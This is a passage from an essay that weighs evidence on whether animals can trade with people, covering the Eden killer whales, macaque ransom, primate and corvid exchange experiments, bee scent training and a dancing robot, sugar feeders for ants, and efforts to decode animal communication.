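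### The killer whales of Eden

At Eden, on the coast of New South Wales in Australia, killer whales helped people hunt larger whales. This is the most famous bargain between people and wild animals, but it has the worst evidence. People reported it for almost a century, according to *Ancestry testing of "Old Tom," a killer whale central to mutualistic interactions* (2023). Whaling there had stopped by 1928, and killer whales had become a rare sight. One, known as Old Tom, washed up dead in 1930, and his skeleton still exists.

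The Thaua, the Aboriginal people of the Eden area, thought of the killer whales as brothers and as their reincarnated dead. In *Evolutionary secrets of 'Old Tom' and the killer whales of Eden revealed* (2023), the Thaua custodian Steven Holmes explains that the killer whales herded other whales in the bay for the whalers to kill, and the whalers gave them the tongue in return. People called this the Law of the Tongue. By local accounts, the killer whales came to the whaling station and slapped the water with their tails to call the men out.

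If it worked like that, it was trade, and in one way a clearer case than the honeyguides, because the whalers had the carcass tied up and gave up a tongue they could have kept. They didn't give up much, though. They wanted blubber and whalebone, and in the usual telling they left a dead whale in the water for a day or two anyway, until it bloated enough to float.

According to a legend told in Eden, the killer whales left because a man named John Logan broke their agreement with the whalers in the 1920s by dragging a carcass away from one of them, Old Tom, who lost teeth in the struggle. If that were true, wild animals would have refused to work for someone who didn't give them their share. But the American Genetic Association notes that the reason they left is still disputed, and that a shortage of whales to hunt is another possible cause. Also, Old Tom, the one Logan supposedly cheated,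 was still around in 1930, when his body washed up.

DNA sequenced from one of his teeth had no close match among living killer whales, so his group has probably died out, leaving no family to ask.

### Monkeys that take belongings hostage

At the Uluwatu temple in Bali, wild long-tailed macaques steal inedible things from tourists, such as hats, glasses and phones, and return them for food. *Cohort dominance rank and “robbing and bartering” among subadult male long-tailed macaques* divides this into three steps: the monkey grabs the object, holds on to it, and exchanges it once a person offers food, so the person makes the first offer.

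Leca, Gunst and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours*, found that older monkeys are better at both robbing and bartering, which suggests they learn from experience. Adults and near-adults also adjust their demands to the object's value. When they have something that people value highly, such as a phone, they tend to turn down the first offers and wait for more or better food. They settle for less in exchange for objects that people value less.

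This looks more like haggling than anything a honeyguide does, though honeyguides are much more helpful. But a monkey could learn through conditioning that people keep raising their offers while it holds a phone, without knowing what the phone is for. One way to test this would be to let the monkeys steal an unfamiliar object and see whether they judge its value from how upset the owner is, before anyone has traded anything for one. Laboratory experiments in which primates swap tokens for food can separate these explanations more easily.

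Paying a monkey a ransom of fruit for a phone it has taken fits the definition of trade, because both sides gain from the swap and either could refuse it. Suppose the phone is worth $500 to its owner and nothing to the monkey, and the fruit costs $1. The swap leaves the owner $499 better off than if the monkey had kept the phone, but $1 worse off than if they had never met the monkey.

One way to tell trade from extortion is to ask whether both sides would want to meet. Honey hunters walk for kilometres hoping to meet a honeyguide, whereas tourists at Uluwatu hold on to their glasses so that macaques can't steal them and trade them back for food. The offer to spare Grace's ants if they leave the kitchen also fails this test, because the ants would be better off never meeting the person who makes it.

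The ransom also bears on her question about why anyone would negotiate when they can steal. Strength isn't much use when the weaker side can easily destroy the thing both sides care about. People are far stronger than macaques, but they still hand over the ransom because a monkey on a roof can drop the phone or chew it, and chasing the monkey makes that more likely.

### What the cases share

| Animal | What it does without people | When it gets its share |
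|---|---|---|
| Honeyguide | Finds bees' nests, eats insects and any wax it can reach | Once the hunters have opened the nest |
| Laguna dolphin | Hunts mullet | Within seconds of the cast |
| Eden killer whale | Hunts other whales | Soon after the kill |
| Uluwatu macaque | Looks for food and picks up objects | On the spot |

Each of these animals was already doing most of the job, so people only had to add the part it couldn't do. The macaques fit this pattern least well, because wild monkeys don't normally collect sunglasses, but even their trade only involves grabbing things and eating fruit.

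The reward comes so quickly that nobody has to remember what is owed. With the dolphins and the honeyguides, it is also largely a by-product of what the people wanted to do anyway, so promising it would add little.

The two sides also meet repeatedly, but not always as the same individuals. Fishers at Laguna know particular dolphins. A honey hunter may rarely see the same bird twice, but the exchange continues because honeyguides and honey hunters as groups keep meeting.

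The vocabulary is tiny in every case, which partly supports Grace's argument that a little communication can help a lot. A single sound was enough to triple the chance of finding a nest in 15 minutes. But the birds were already looking for somebody to guide, and they only needed the sound to identify a person worth guiding. Asking ants to give up their crumbs for honey they can't see yet is harder, and none of these four animals makes that kind of trade. The macaques come closest, but they give up phones rather than food.

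People also can't use these signals to tell a honeyguide which nests to look for. A Yao honey-hunter can call a bird from well over a hundred metres away, but he can't tell it to skip nests in baobab trees. The Yao never cut down baobabs, because they are too big, and rarely harvest the nests inside them.

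## What does a trading partner need besides a shared signal?

A honey hunter's call can get a bird to lead the way, but it can't settle terms. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought this more demanding kind of deal required speech. In *Leviathan* (1651, *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*), he wrote, "To make Covenant with bruit Beasts, is impossible; because not understanding our speech," they can't accept a right or pass one on. Grace seems to make the same diagnosis.

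But a covenant is only one kind of contract, which Hobbes defines as any mutual transfer of rights. In the simplest contracts, both sides hand over their goods at once, as in a cash purchase. In a covenant, at least one side performs later, and the other has to trust it until then. Hobbes thought speech couldn't secure that trust even between people, because words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed. Without some power to punish cheats, he thought, whoever performs first puts himself at an enemy's mercy. He also thought people could show agreement through their actions or silence, so a simple contract might not need speech at all.

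Hobbes also rules out covenants with God, unless God speaks through revelation or a deputy, because people couldn't otherwise know whether God had accepted them.

Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), in the chapter *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, that "nobody ever saw a dog make a fair and deliberate exchange" of bones with another dog. He thought the human habit of bartering probably comes from reason and speech together. He explained the apparent teamwork of two greyhounds turning a hare towards each other as the result of both dogs wanting the same hare at the same time.

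An editor's note to that chapter points out that it isn't clear why a dog would want to swap one bone for another. If two dogs have similar bones, they gain nothing by swapping, so their failure to swap doesn't show whether they could. A fair test needs an animal that has one thing and would rather have another.

### Able to do the job, or able to agree to it?

Critics of Grace's argument think ants lack something closer to Smith's "reason" than to his "speech". Ants are physically able to clean a cafeteria floor, but they would also have to make a plan, get the rest of the colony to join in, and tell when the floor was clean enough. If the janitor had moved the bin since yesterday, they would have to work out where to take the crumbs. On this view, animals are useful to us only when the job is almost exactly what they evolved to do, as with bees and honey.

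Grace allows for some of this, and suspects that ants may lack a consistent identity as well as concepts and memory. One could reply on her behalf that many of the jobs need only about as much understanding as a dog has. A dog can learn to respond to a particular smell with a particular action, even though it can't draw up a cleaning schedule. An ant colony that could learn as much might do quite well at clearing bread off a floor.

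The critics' objection, though, confuses being unable to do a job well with being unable to agree to do it. A three-year-old can agree to tidy a bedroom in return for ice cream and then put all the books in the bath. Honeybees pollinate almond trees very well, but they can't agree to anything.

An employer can plan for workers who plan badly, so bad planning mostly affects the price of hiring them. The planning objection is therefore serious for cheap jobs like cleaning the cafeteria floor, where supervision would soon cost as much as the ants save. It is much weaker for expensive jobs like clearing a pipe, where even fairly unintelligent ants might be worth supervising.

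An animal that can communicate with us may still be unable to make an agreement. It has to recognise an offer, which means understanding that it will get something if it does something. If the reward comes later, it has to connect the reward with the work and wait for it. It may need to remember individual people so that it can avoid those who have cheated it. If it gets the reward first, it has to keep its promise afterwards. And if the partner is a whole colony, the agreement has to bind every member.

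| Exchange | Recognise the offer | Wait for pay | Remember the partner | Keep a promise | Bind the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping a token for a grape | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Cleaning a floor, with pay afterwards | Yes | Yes | Only to avoid cheats | No | Yes |
| Cleaning a floor, with pay in advance | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaving a kitchen and staying out | Yes | Depends on when the honey comes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

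People can choose terms that require less of the animal. If the cafeteria pays the ants after they clean, only the cafeteria has to keep a promise. It could even pay by the crumb, using a machine that gives an ant a sip of syrup for each crumb it drops off. No ant would then have to remember anything for longer than it takes to cross the floor. If a crumb weighs 2 milligrams, 50 grams of crumbs a night would mean 25,000 sips.

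Ants can be given honey when they deliver a crumb, but staying out of a kitchen has no moment of delivery. If the colony gets the honey when it leaves, it can eat it and come back the next week. If it gets honey every day the kitchen stays empty, it has to work out that the honey is a reward for staying away. Grace offers this deal as an example of how little communication trade needs, but it probably requires more of the ants than cleaning the cafeteria would.

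### Monkeys with money

Quite a few animals seem able to recognise an offer, at least after training. Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006), in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, taught captive capuchin monkeys to exchange small aluminium discs for food. A monkey usually started a session with 12 discs. Two experimenters stood on opposite sides of its box, each holding food in one hand and keeping the other open, and the monkey put a disc in the open hand of the one it wanted to buy from.

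Three monkeys split their discs between apple and either grapes or gelatin cubes. The experimenters then halved the price of apple by giving two pieces per disc, and cut the budget to nine or ten discs so that each monkey could still buy roughly what it had been buying before. The monkeys' average apple purchases rose from 5.6 pieces to 13.8, from 5.0 to 12.8, and from 6.1 to 9.0.

The monkey that went from 6.1 to 9.0 may not have noticed the price. If it had ignored prices and gone to each experimenter half the time, it would have bought 6 pieces before the change and 9 after, because each disc now bought twice as much. The other two raised the share of their budget they spent on apple from under half to around two-thirds, which is harder to explain by inattention.

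In later experiments, five monkeys traded with experimenters who sometimes changed the amount of food after taking the disc. One experimenter showed one piece of apple and gave it, while another showed two and always took one away. The monkeys made 79% of their trades with the first, although both gave one piece. Chen and colleagues interpret this as loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain.

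It also looks a bit like avoiding a cheat, but the monkeys would trade with an unreliable experimenter if he gave more on average. When the alternative was a reliable single piece, they made 87% of their trades with an experimenter who showed two pieces and took one back half the time, which gave them 1.5 pieces on average.

In the test where both experimenters gave one piece of food, the capuchins took eight to ten sessions of 12 trades to settle on a preference, after several days of trials to get used to the new arrangement. A person who understood the offer would need about one trade with each experimenter. Leca and colleagues describe a token as something that gets its value through its association with food, which is how conditioning works. So the capuchins can respond to prices, but they may be learning what each experimenter gives instead of understanding an offer.

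### Chimpanzees that would rather eat the apple

A monkey loses nothing by giving up a metal disc, because the disc is useless to it. When people barter, they usually give up something they could have used. In *Chimpanzee Autarky* (autarky means living without trade), Brosnan, Grady and colleagues (2008) therefore gave chimpanzees food and let them exchange it for other food.

Ten of the chimpanzees lived in Texas and had little experience of experiments. They had already learned to exchange tokens, so the researchers gave them plain popcorn, which they didn't like, and offered grapes in return. The chimpanzees wanted the grapes and held out all sorts of objects from their surroundings, but rarely the popcorn. They seem to have understood that they could trade something without knowing what the researchers wanted, or they were hoping to get the grapes for something worthless. They needed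 more training before they would swap food.

Then each chimpanzee got 30 pieces of one food and could eat them or swap them one at a time. Four other chimpanzees, in Georgia, did a similar test with different foods. The table compares how often the chimpanzees picked a food when choosing between two with how often they gave up the other food to get it.

| Food they had | Food on offer | Chose the offered food in a free choice | Swapped for it |
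|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot (Texas) | Grape | 90% | 93% |
| Cucumber (Texas) | Grape | 83% | 52% |
| Apple (Texas) | Grape | 79% | 2% |
| Cucumber (Georgia) | M&M | 100% | 96% |
| Cucumber (Georgia) | Sweet potato | 100% | 68% |
| Sweet potato (Georgia) | M&M | 100% | 63% |

The chimpanzees clearly could barter, and they almost never swapped a food for a much worse one. But when the food they held was nearly as good as the food on offer, they often ate it instead of trading. Some of this may be reasonable. Choosing an M&M over sweet potato every time shows which a chimpanzee likes better, but not by how much, and a small improvement might not be worth the effort of handing something back.

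Brosnan and colleagues suggest two other reasons. One is that whoever hands over food first might lose it, so a trade is worth the risk only if the expected gain is large. The experimenters never cheated, but a chimpanzee living among other chimpanzees might be right to be careful. The other is that chimpanzees respect possession but not ownership. They generally won't take food from another chimpanzee's hand, but they will take food it has put down, so nobody can build up a stock to trade with.

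This explanation is fairly favorable to Grace's argument, because nearly everything she wants to buy from ants is a service. Brosnan and colleagues expect animals to exchange services, such as grooming, before they exchange goods, because no one has to own or guard a service.

The Georgia chimpanzees give her argument less support. Three of the four had had language training since infancy, yet they passed up good swaps much as the Texas ones did. If chimpanzees failed to trade mainly because they lacked a shared language, we might expect these three to trade more readily. The test is weak, because it involved only four animals, used different foods, and nobody had trained them to negotiate. But it does suggest that being able to exchange symbols with people isn't enough to make chimpanzees trade readily.

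### Waiting to be paid

Most work takes time, so an animal employee would need to be able to wait for its reward. Crows and ravens do this surprisingly well. Scientific American's *Self-Controlled Crows Ace the Marshmallow Test* describes tests in which each bird got a piece of food and could exchange it for something better after a delay of between a few seconds and ten minutes. The birds would hold on to bread to get sausage later, but they wouldn't wait for a second piece of bread. An employer could presumably solve this by offering better food rather than more of the same.

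According to *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*, the few crows and parrots tested wait about as long as primates do. Dufour, Wascher and colleagues (2011) observed in *Corvids can decide if a future exchange is worth waiting for* that the birds also tend to decide early in a trial whether to hold out for the exchange. Deciding early is more like weighing an offer than losing patience.

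In those tests, the bird only has to avoid eating something it already has. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested whether ravens would pick up something useless now because they could trade it later. They first trained four ravens to exchange a particular token for food, with 35 practice trials. The ravens then saw the experimenter ask for the token when they didn't have one. An hour later, in another place, someone who had never bartered with the birds offered them a tray with the token and three other objects. The ravens could trade the token for food 15 minutes after that.

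The ravens could choose three times per trial, and they picked the token 143 times out of 144. They later exchanged about 78% of the tokens they had taken. When they had to wait 17 hours overnight, they still chose the token and exchanged it in 23 of 24 trials.

A simpler explanation is that practice had made the token attractive in itself, so the ravens were picking a favourite object instead of planning a trade. Kabadayi and Osvath tried to rule this out by adding a piece of food to the tray that was less valuable than the reward for the token. The ravens chose the token over the food in 73% of trials when they had to wait 15 minutes, and in every trial when the wait was much shorter. If they had simply liked the token, the delay shouldn't have mattered.

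I don't think this fully settles it. In the short-delay version, the birds walked past the buyer just before choosing, which reminded them what the token was for. Planning results also don't always carry over between species in this family of birds. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* notes that scrub jays seemed to store food where they expected to go without breakfast, but Canada jays failed a similar test. Still, whether or not the ravens were planning, they gave up food now for a better reward later, and most paid work requires something like that.

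### Remembering who paid

Dogs, which Smith used as an example, can be trained to feed one another. Gfrerer and Taborsky (2017), in *Working dogs cooperate among one another by generalised reciprocity*, trained male Swiss army dogs to pull a rope that moved food to a dog in the next kennel. The dog that pulled got nothing. The dogs needed two to three weeks of twice-daily training before they would pull seven times in a row for another dog.

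Eleven dogs then spent time next to partners that either fed them in this way or didn't. They later pulled more often for a dog that had fed them than for one that hadn't. But they also pulled more often for a stranger if other dogs had fed them than if other dogs hadn't. In a second experiment, ten new dogs pulled about as often for a stranger as for the dog that had helped them. Only one of the 21 dogs pulled when the next kennel was empty, so they weren't just pulling out of habit.

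Dogs do return favours, which Smith might not have expected, but they don't seem to care who gets them. Gfrerer and Taborsky describe the rule as "help anyone if helped by someone". Following it takes little memory, and it can keep a group cooperating. But it's a poor basis for hiring, because a dog paid in advance might do the work for somebody else.

Pet dogs did even less for people. McGetrick, Poncet and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs fail to reciprocate the receipt of food from a human*, introduced 21 dogs to one person who pressed a button that gave the dogs food and another whose button did nothing. Each dog had 50 trials with each person. The dogs had also learned to press a button, and could then give the people chocolates or nuts.

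They pressed no more often for the helpful person than for the unhelpful one, and no more often when someone was in the next room to eat the snack than when the room was empty. They were no quicker to approach the helpful person afterwards. A second study with a different set-up gave the same result.

McGetrick and colleagues suspect that the dogs never noticed that the person was feeding them. If so, the problem arose before the dogs had to remember their partner. In other experiments, dogs have told generous people from stingy ones. *Do pet dogs reciprocate the receipt of food* (McGetrick, Fux and colleagues, 2024) describes the findings on dogs' reciprocity as inconsistent. Crows and ravens might judge their partners more carefully. *Familiarity with the experimenter influences the performance of Common ravens* raises the possibility that birds offered cheese in exchange for bread consider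 whether the experimenter is reliable, as children do in similar tests.

None of these experiments tests whether an animal can keep a promise. Such a test would be hard to design because an animal without language has no obvious way to make one. Feeding a dog first and watching what it does comes close, but the dog never agreed to anything. For this requirement, Hobbes was probably right that speech has to come first.

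### Who could agree for an ant colony?

Asking an ant queen to get the ants out of a kitchen wouldn't help, because she lays eggs and doesn't give orders, and no other ant is in charge either.

Colonies still reach decisions. Biologists have worked out how this happens in small ants of the genus *Temnothorax*, which live in cracks in rocks and in hollow acorns. When something destroys their nest, scouts search for a new one. A scout that finds a usable hole goes back and leads another ant to it, but waits longer to do so if the hole is poor. The second ant inspects the hole and may fetch a third, so good holes gather visitors faster. Once enough ants are in one hole, the scouts stop leading nestmates there and start carrying them, and soon the whole colony has moved.

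An ant colony can move home together without a leader, which a crowd of people often can't do. If every scout understood "there will be honey in the garden if you all leave", the colony might use the same process to decide and move. The process might also fail, because the ants decide by inspecting holes, and a scout that visited the garden before the promised honey arrived would find nothing worth reporting.

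An agreement with one ant to stay out of the kitchen would be nearly worthless, because thousands of others could still come in. Similarly, trading with one macaque for a phone doesn't stop another from taking your hat. People solve this problem with managers who can sign for a company and courts that hold the company to the agreement. Ants may have less need for what Hobbes called a common power to enforce agreements, since ants in a colony don't seem to have the rival ambitions that worried him. Their main difficulty would be getting the terms to the colony.

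### Trading without a word

People can trade with almost no shared language. In the fifth century BC, the Greek historian Herodotus recorded a Carthaginian story about trading with a people on the African coast beyond the Strait of Gibraltar. The Carthaginians laid out their goods on the beach, returned to their ships and raised a smoke signal. The local people then came down, put some gold next to the goods and withdrew. If the Carthaginians thought the gold was enough, they took it and left. If not, they went back to their ships and waited for more. According to Herodotus, neither side cheated.

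Historians later called this silent trade, and some doubt that it happened as described. Herodotus was repeating what Carthaginians said, and writers told very similar stories about other places for centuries after, often without having seen the trade themselves. Merchants also had good reasons to be vague about where their gold came from, and real traders may have used interpreters or brokers.

It doesn't matter much whether the story is a legend, because tourists do nearly the same thing every day. A tourist who speaks no Turkish can buy a melon in Istanbul by pointing at it and holding up some money. The seller shakes his head, the tourist adds a coin, and they have a deal. This fits Hobbes's view that actions and silence can signify a contract.

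The tourist and the melon seller share hardly any words, but both already know what buying is. They can guess what the other wants, and they know that a shake of the head means the offer is too low. The Georgia chimpanzees were in nearly the opposite position. Most had far more training in symbols than the tourist has in Turkish, but they still ate sweet potatoes they could have swapped for chocolate.

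"Communication" therefore covers several barriers, and a shared language would remove only some of them. It would help most with animals that can already overcome the others, so Grace's claim about communication fits ravens better than ants. A raven that can save a token overnight and trade it in the morning could probably do a lot more for us if we could tell it what we wanted. It's much less clear that words would be enough for ants, which would also need to understand an offer of something they can't yet smell, and stay away from the crumbs after eating the honey.

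## What happens when people do learn to signal to animals?

If poor communication is the main reason people don't trade with animals, better signals should lead to more exchange. Researchers have found better signals for several animals, mostly insects, and some seem to work well enough to change a harvest. But a signal can either offer an animal an exchange or just push it towards something people want. One way to tell which is to ask what happens if the animal ignores the signal. A honeyguide that leads nobody to a nest, for example, gets no wax. If an animal gets its reward either way, people are steering it rather than trading with it, even if it enjoys the food.

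### Telling bees which flowers to visit

A grower who rents beehives can't stop the bees from flying to the neighbour's field. Walter Farina, a biologist at the University of Buenos Aires, has tried to fix this with smells.

A sunflower gives off more than 300 scented chemicals, according to Courthouse News, which interviewed Farina. His team made a mixture of just three that bees confuse with the real scent. *Targeted crop pollination by training honey bees* (2023), a review by Farina's group, explains how to test such a mixture. A bee sticks out its tongue when sugar water touches its antennae. If a smell comes with the sugar water a few times, the bee then sticks out its tongue for the smell alone. Bees that had learned the fake scent responded to the real one too. But bees that had learned the real scent could tell that the fake was different, so the method probably works best on bees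 that haven't visited the crop yet.

To use the scent, a beekeeper mixes about one drop into a litre of sugar syrup and puts the syrup in the hive when the crop starts to bloom. Bees pass food to each other mouth to mouth, so the smell soon spreads through the hive. *Scientists 'scent train' honeybees to boost sunflowers' seed production* (2020) reports that bees from these hives visited sunflowers more and brought back more sunflower pollen, and that seed production rose by 29 to 57%. The researchers used the smell of jasmine as a control.

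Farina, Arenas and colleagues (2022), in *In-hive learning of specific mimic odours*, gave some colonies in apple and pear orchards scented syrup and gave others the same syrup without the scent. The scent was the signal, and the unscented syrup was a control because extra syrup alone can make a hive busier. Apple trees in the plot with the scent-trained bees had 38.5% more fruit, and pear trees had 14.9% more.

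These figures are weak evidence that a signal alone has value, because each comes from comparing just two plots, with 30 trees counted in each, and two plots can differ for many other reasons. When the researchers compared 11 apple plots with 11 others and weighed the crop, the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.065).

Older attempts also had mixed results. In the 1930s and 1940s, German and Soviet researchers soaked real flowers in syrup and reported more bees on the crop and more seed, but a 1958 study of apples and red clover found no gain. The sunflower result is the most impressive, but Farina is a co-inventor on the patents for the scents and owns shares in the company that licenses them. The result would be more convincing if a team with no financial interest replicated it.

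Even a small gain would make the syrup a bargain for the grower. A hive gets at most about 1.5 litres, which contains roughly 0.9 kilograms of sugar and costs $1.40 at the price Grace used for her ants.

The bees aren't bargaining, though, because they get the syrup before they do any work and keep it even if they go to the neighbour's clover instead. They don't seem to treat the scent as a request either. According to Farina's review, when a smell fills the hive without food, bees later tend to avoid landing where they smell it. They learn from the syrup to associate its scent with sugar, which is ordinary conditioning.

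The syrup used to teach bees to visit pear flowers is misleading, because it is 50% sugar and pear nectar is only about 7%. Farina's group suspects that some bees come for the nectar, find it weak and switch to collecting pollen, which pear flowers have plenty of.

Estravis-Barcala, Palottini and Farina (2021), in *Learning of a mimic odor combined with nectar nonsugar compounds*, added caffeine and the amino acid arginine to the scented syrup. Both occur naturally in nectar, and together they help bees remember smells. Sunflowers near these hives had 20% more seed by weight than sunflowers near hives given the scented syrup alone. The hives stood in groups around a single field, and the researchers sampled 20 flower heads per treatment, so hive location could explain some of the difference. If the result holds up, people can get more work out of bees by improving their memory, still without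 negotiating with them.

### The dancing robot

Bees also give each other directions by dancing. A forager that has found food runs across the comb while waggling its body. A longer waggle means the food is farther away, and the angle of the run shows the direction relative to the sun. If people could do the dance, they could in principle send bees to whichever trees needed pollinating.

*Dancing Honey bee Robot Elicits Dance-Following and Recruits Foragers* (Landgraf, Bierbach and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot built to signal to honeybees by dancing. The robot was a bee-sized piece of sponge wrapped in plastic, with a vibrating wing and a tube that released drops of sugar water. A converted plotter, a machine normally used for drawing, moved it through the dance.

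Bees rarely followed this robot's dance. In 13 days, in a hive of 3,000 to 4,000 bees, the researchers saw 80 cases of a bee following it, and on five of the days they saw none. The bees that did follow stayed for about seven waggles on average, compared with about five for a live dancer. But live dancers often draw a crowd, and the robot almost never had more than one follower at a time. The Week's *When and how could humans talk to animals?* overstates the bees' obedience when it repeats a description of the robot as one that would "essentially emit commands that the honeybees would obey".

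The researchers had trained bees to use feeders 200 metres from the hive and then taken the feeders away. They also wanted to know where the bees that followed the robot went, and managed to fit radar transponders to four of them.

Only two of these bees had followed dances that pointed somewhere they didn't know. One followed 31 waggles, flew to the place the robot had indicated, then checked her old feeder. The other followed 47 waggles, set off in a direction between the indicated place and her old feeder, then veered towards the old feeder. A third bee, which knew both feeders, flew to the one the robot indicated once she began following the robot properly. The fourth took little interest and went to her usual feeder every time.

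Landgraf and colleagues fairly call these numbers anecdotal. In an earlier, less successful trial described in *RoboBee speaks honeybee dance language*, the bees left the hive after meeting the robot but went back to their old feeders. Wang, Chen and Menzel (2025) suggest that bees combine even a real dance with their own memory of the landscape, so a bee that knows the area may not simply follow the directions.

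So far, the scented syrup has been much more useful than the robot's dance, even though it is a far cruder signal. Bees share food, so one feeding can reach thousands of them. The robot experiment needed four people and got about six followers a day.

Even a perfect robot could only tell bees where food is. As far as anyone knows, the dance can't express an offer such as "if you pollinate those trees, we'll leave you more honey". In these tests, there was no food at any of the places the robot pointed to. According to Farina's review, bees can lose interest in an attractant that never leads to a reward, so a farmer with a dancing robot would probably have to use it to direct them to real food.

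### Honey for the ants

Grace's minimal bargain was to give ants a plate of honey in the garden if they left the house. Growers have tried something very similar, offering ants better sugar elsewhere in the hope that they will stop guarding mealybugs and aphids for their honeydew.

In *Use of Sugar Dispensers to Disrupt Ant Attendance and Improve Biological Control*, Parrilli, Profeta and colleagues (2021) hung tubes of sugar water on vines in four Italian vineyards with mealybugs. They also released wasps and ladybirds that attack mealybugs, in plots with and without sugar. In one vineyard, mealybugs infested 13% of the grape bunches in the plot with sugar and 73% in the plot without. In another, the figures were 17% and 43%. In the other two vineyards the sugar made almost no difference, and in one of those there were usually more ants on the vines with sugar.

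*Use of Sugar Dispensers at Lower Density* (Burgio, Magagnoli and colleagues, 2025) repeated the trial with 80 tubes per hectare instead of 120. Infestation fell by 22%, compared with 39% in the first trial.

A Swedish experiment followed the ants more closely. In *Ecological intensification for biocontrol of aphids requires severing myrmecophily*, Larsson Herrera, Badra and colleagues (2024) put artificial honeydew, made of sugar and amino acids, at the foot of about half the trees in an apple orchard. In 2019 they started after the rosy apple aphid, which looked like the more damaging of the two aphid species counted, had already settled on the trees. In 2020 they started before either species arrived.

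| Year and aphid | Colonies with ants, trees with sugar | Colonies with ants, trees without | Share of all colonies on trees without sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, rosy apple aphid | 40% | 51% | 46% |
| 2019, green apple aphid | 57% | 70% | 79% |
| 2020, rosy apple aphid | 22% | 60% | 68% |
| 2020, green apple aphid | 55% | 62% | 63% |

In 2019, the trees with sugar and the trees without it had roughly equal numbers of rosy apple aphid colonies, as you would expect if the sugar did nothing. In 2020, the trees with sugar had less than half as many colonies as the others. The 2020 result is more convincing because the researchers had deliberately put the sugar where aphids were worst the year before. Borbély and Nagy (2022), in *Providing sugar sources for ants improves the biological control of Aphis spp*, also found fewer ants guarding aphids, and fewer aphids, in Hungarian orchards with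 sugar feeders.

Ants will often leave one source of food for a better one. But giving them syrup isn't a trade, because an ant can drink it, go on guarding its aphids and still get syrup the next day, as some apparently did. That's fine for a grower, who only needs fewer aphids, but not for a household that wants no ants at all on the kitchen counter.

This somewhat weakens Grace's claim, because if sugar can move ants without a shared language, the lack of one can't be the whole reason people don't feed ants to get them out of the way. Another explanation is the cost of labour. Each tube in the first Italian trial held about 44 grams of sugar, and the researchers filled it about seven times over the summer. For 120 tubes, that comes to 37 kilograms of sugar per hectare, or $55 at Grace's price. If each filling takes two minutes, the work comes to 28 hours, or $980 at the $35 an hour she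 allows for cleaning, so human labour is the main expense, as it was in the cafeteria.

Language could lower that bill. Ants that understood the arrangement could all come to one big feeder at the end of the row, so the grower wouldn't need 120 small ones.

### Rice in Bali

Feeding ants to keep them out of the way might be an old idea. The American writer David Abram stayed with a family in Bali who put small platters of rice at the corners of their buildings every day, and ants took the rice. Abram concluded that the rice marked a boundary, which the family hoped the ants would respect by staying out of the house.

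Abram's hostess told him that the rice was for the household spirits, and she explained it again in Indonesian when he asked about the word she had used. Abram's account of what the family was really doing would make this a good example of Grace's bargain, but it is his own theory and contradicts what they told him.

He could still be right about the effect. A ritual might keep ants out of a house whatever its stated purpose, and that might help the ritual survive. But feeding ants could also produce more ants. The Swedish orchard offers a little evidence against this, since Larsson Herrera and colleagues found no significant change in ant numbers during either season. Results from a few months of sugar water may not apply, though, to a house where people put out rice every day for years. To find out, somebody would have to stop the rice in some compounds and count the ants indoors.

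Either way, the ants had no deal with the hostess, because they got rice every day no matter where they had been the day before. Any deal she had would have been with the spirits.

### Poison and morphine

A signal that brings ants to food can also be used to kill them. *Assessing Dispenser-Based Control on Mealybug* (2026) compared plain sugar feeders with feeders containing a borate insecticide in two Virginia vineyards. The poisoned feeders attracted many ants at first, then fewer. The poison acts slowly enough for foragers to carry it home and share it with the nest. Bees spread the sunflower scent through a hive in the same way, by sharing food.

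Grapes in plots without feeders had the most mealybugs, so both kinds of feeder may have helped. The grower can therefore choose between feeding the ants and poisoning them, and the ants have no obvious way to tell which they are getting. Grace's plate of honey has the same problem, because an ant that understood the offer would still need some reason to believe it.

Mogensen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to keep ants returning to the feeders. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Manipulated ants*, they gave wood ants sugar water containing morphine. After a week the ants preferred it to plain sugar water, although ants that had never had morphine tended to avoid it. The preference wore off after six to nine days without the drug. It may have been a learned taste rather than an addiction, since other research suggests that insects lack the receptors that opioids act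 on in mammals.

This is clearly not a negotiation, and the paper's title doesn't present it as one. Animals use such tricks too. Mogensen and colleagues describe an aphid that puts dopamine in its honeydew, which may make the ants guarding it more aggressive. The aphids that growers are trying to outbid might also be drugging their ants.

### A vending machine for monkeys

The insects above got their food whether or not they cooperated, but wild capuchin monkeys in a Costa Rican forest had to touch a screen to get food from a box. Nautilus' *What Happens When You Put an AI-Powered Banana Casino* (2026) describes the box, which researchers fitted with a camera, a touchscreen and a supply of dried banana slices. The screen turns on when a program recognises a capuchin's face, and a monkey that touches it gets a slice. Sixteen monkeys interacted with the box, ten learned to get bananas from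 it, and eight of those formed a strong link between the screen and the reward. Some of them kissed the screen instead of using their hands.

A monkey that doesn't touch the screen gets nothing, and it can always walk away. The researchers get information about how wild monkeys learn. Each side does something the other wants, and either could refuse, so this is more like trade than the bee or ant cases.

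The monkeys still didn't receive an offer they could understand in advance. The first one to try the box climbed on it and slapped it before he touched the screen and got his banana. He learned quickly, but from the reward, so this was also conditioning.

The machine solves some of the practical problems of paying animals. It pays at once, and nobody has to sit in the forest handing out bananas. The researchers hope the next version will recognise individual monkeys and give each one a test at its own level. It could then also record what each monkey had done and was owed, so the monkey wouldn't have to remember. Finding useful work for the monkeys is harder, because touching a screen has little value to anyone except primatologists.

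### Decoding animal signals

Of these signals, only the bee dance required people to understand much of what animals communicate to each other. Several projects now use machine learning to study animal communication. Project CETI studies the clicks of sperm whales, and the Earth Species Project works on a range of animals. In 2025, Google announced DolphinGemma, a model trained on recordings of dolphins to predict the next sound, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. That year, researchers who study dolphin whistles won the first Coller Dolittle Prize, which is awarded for progress towards two-way communication with animals.

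Someone could predict a whistle without knowing what it means, or know what it means without being able to use it. The biologists Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi proposed a stricter test in a 2023 essay in *Current Biology*. As The Week summarises it, a machine would have to use the animal's own signals in a variety of contexts and get a measurable response, as if the animal were communicating with its own kind.

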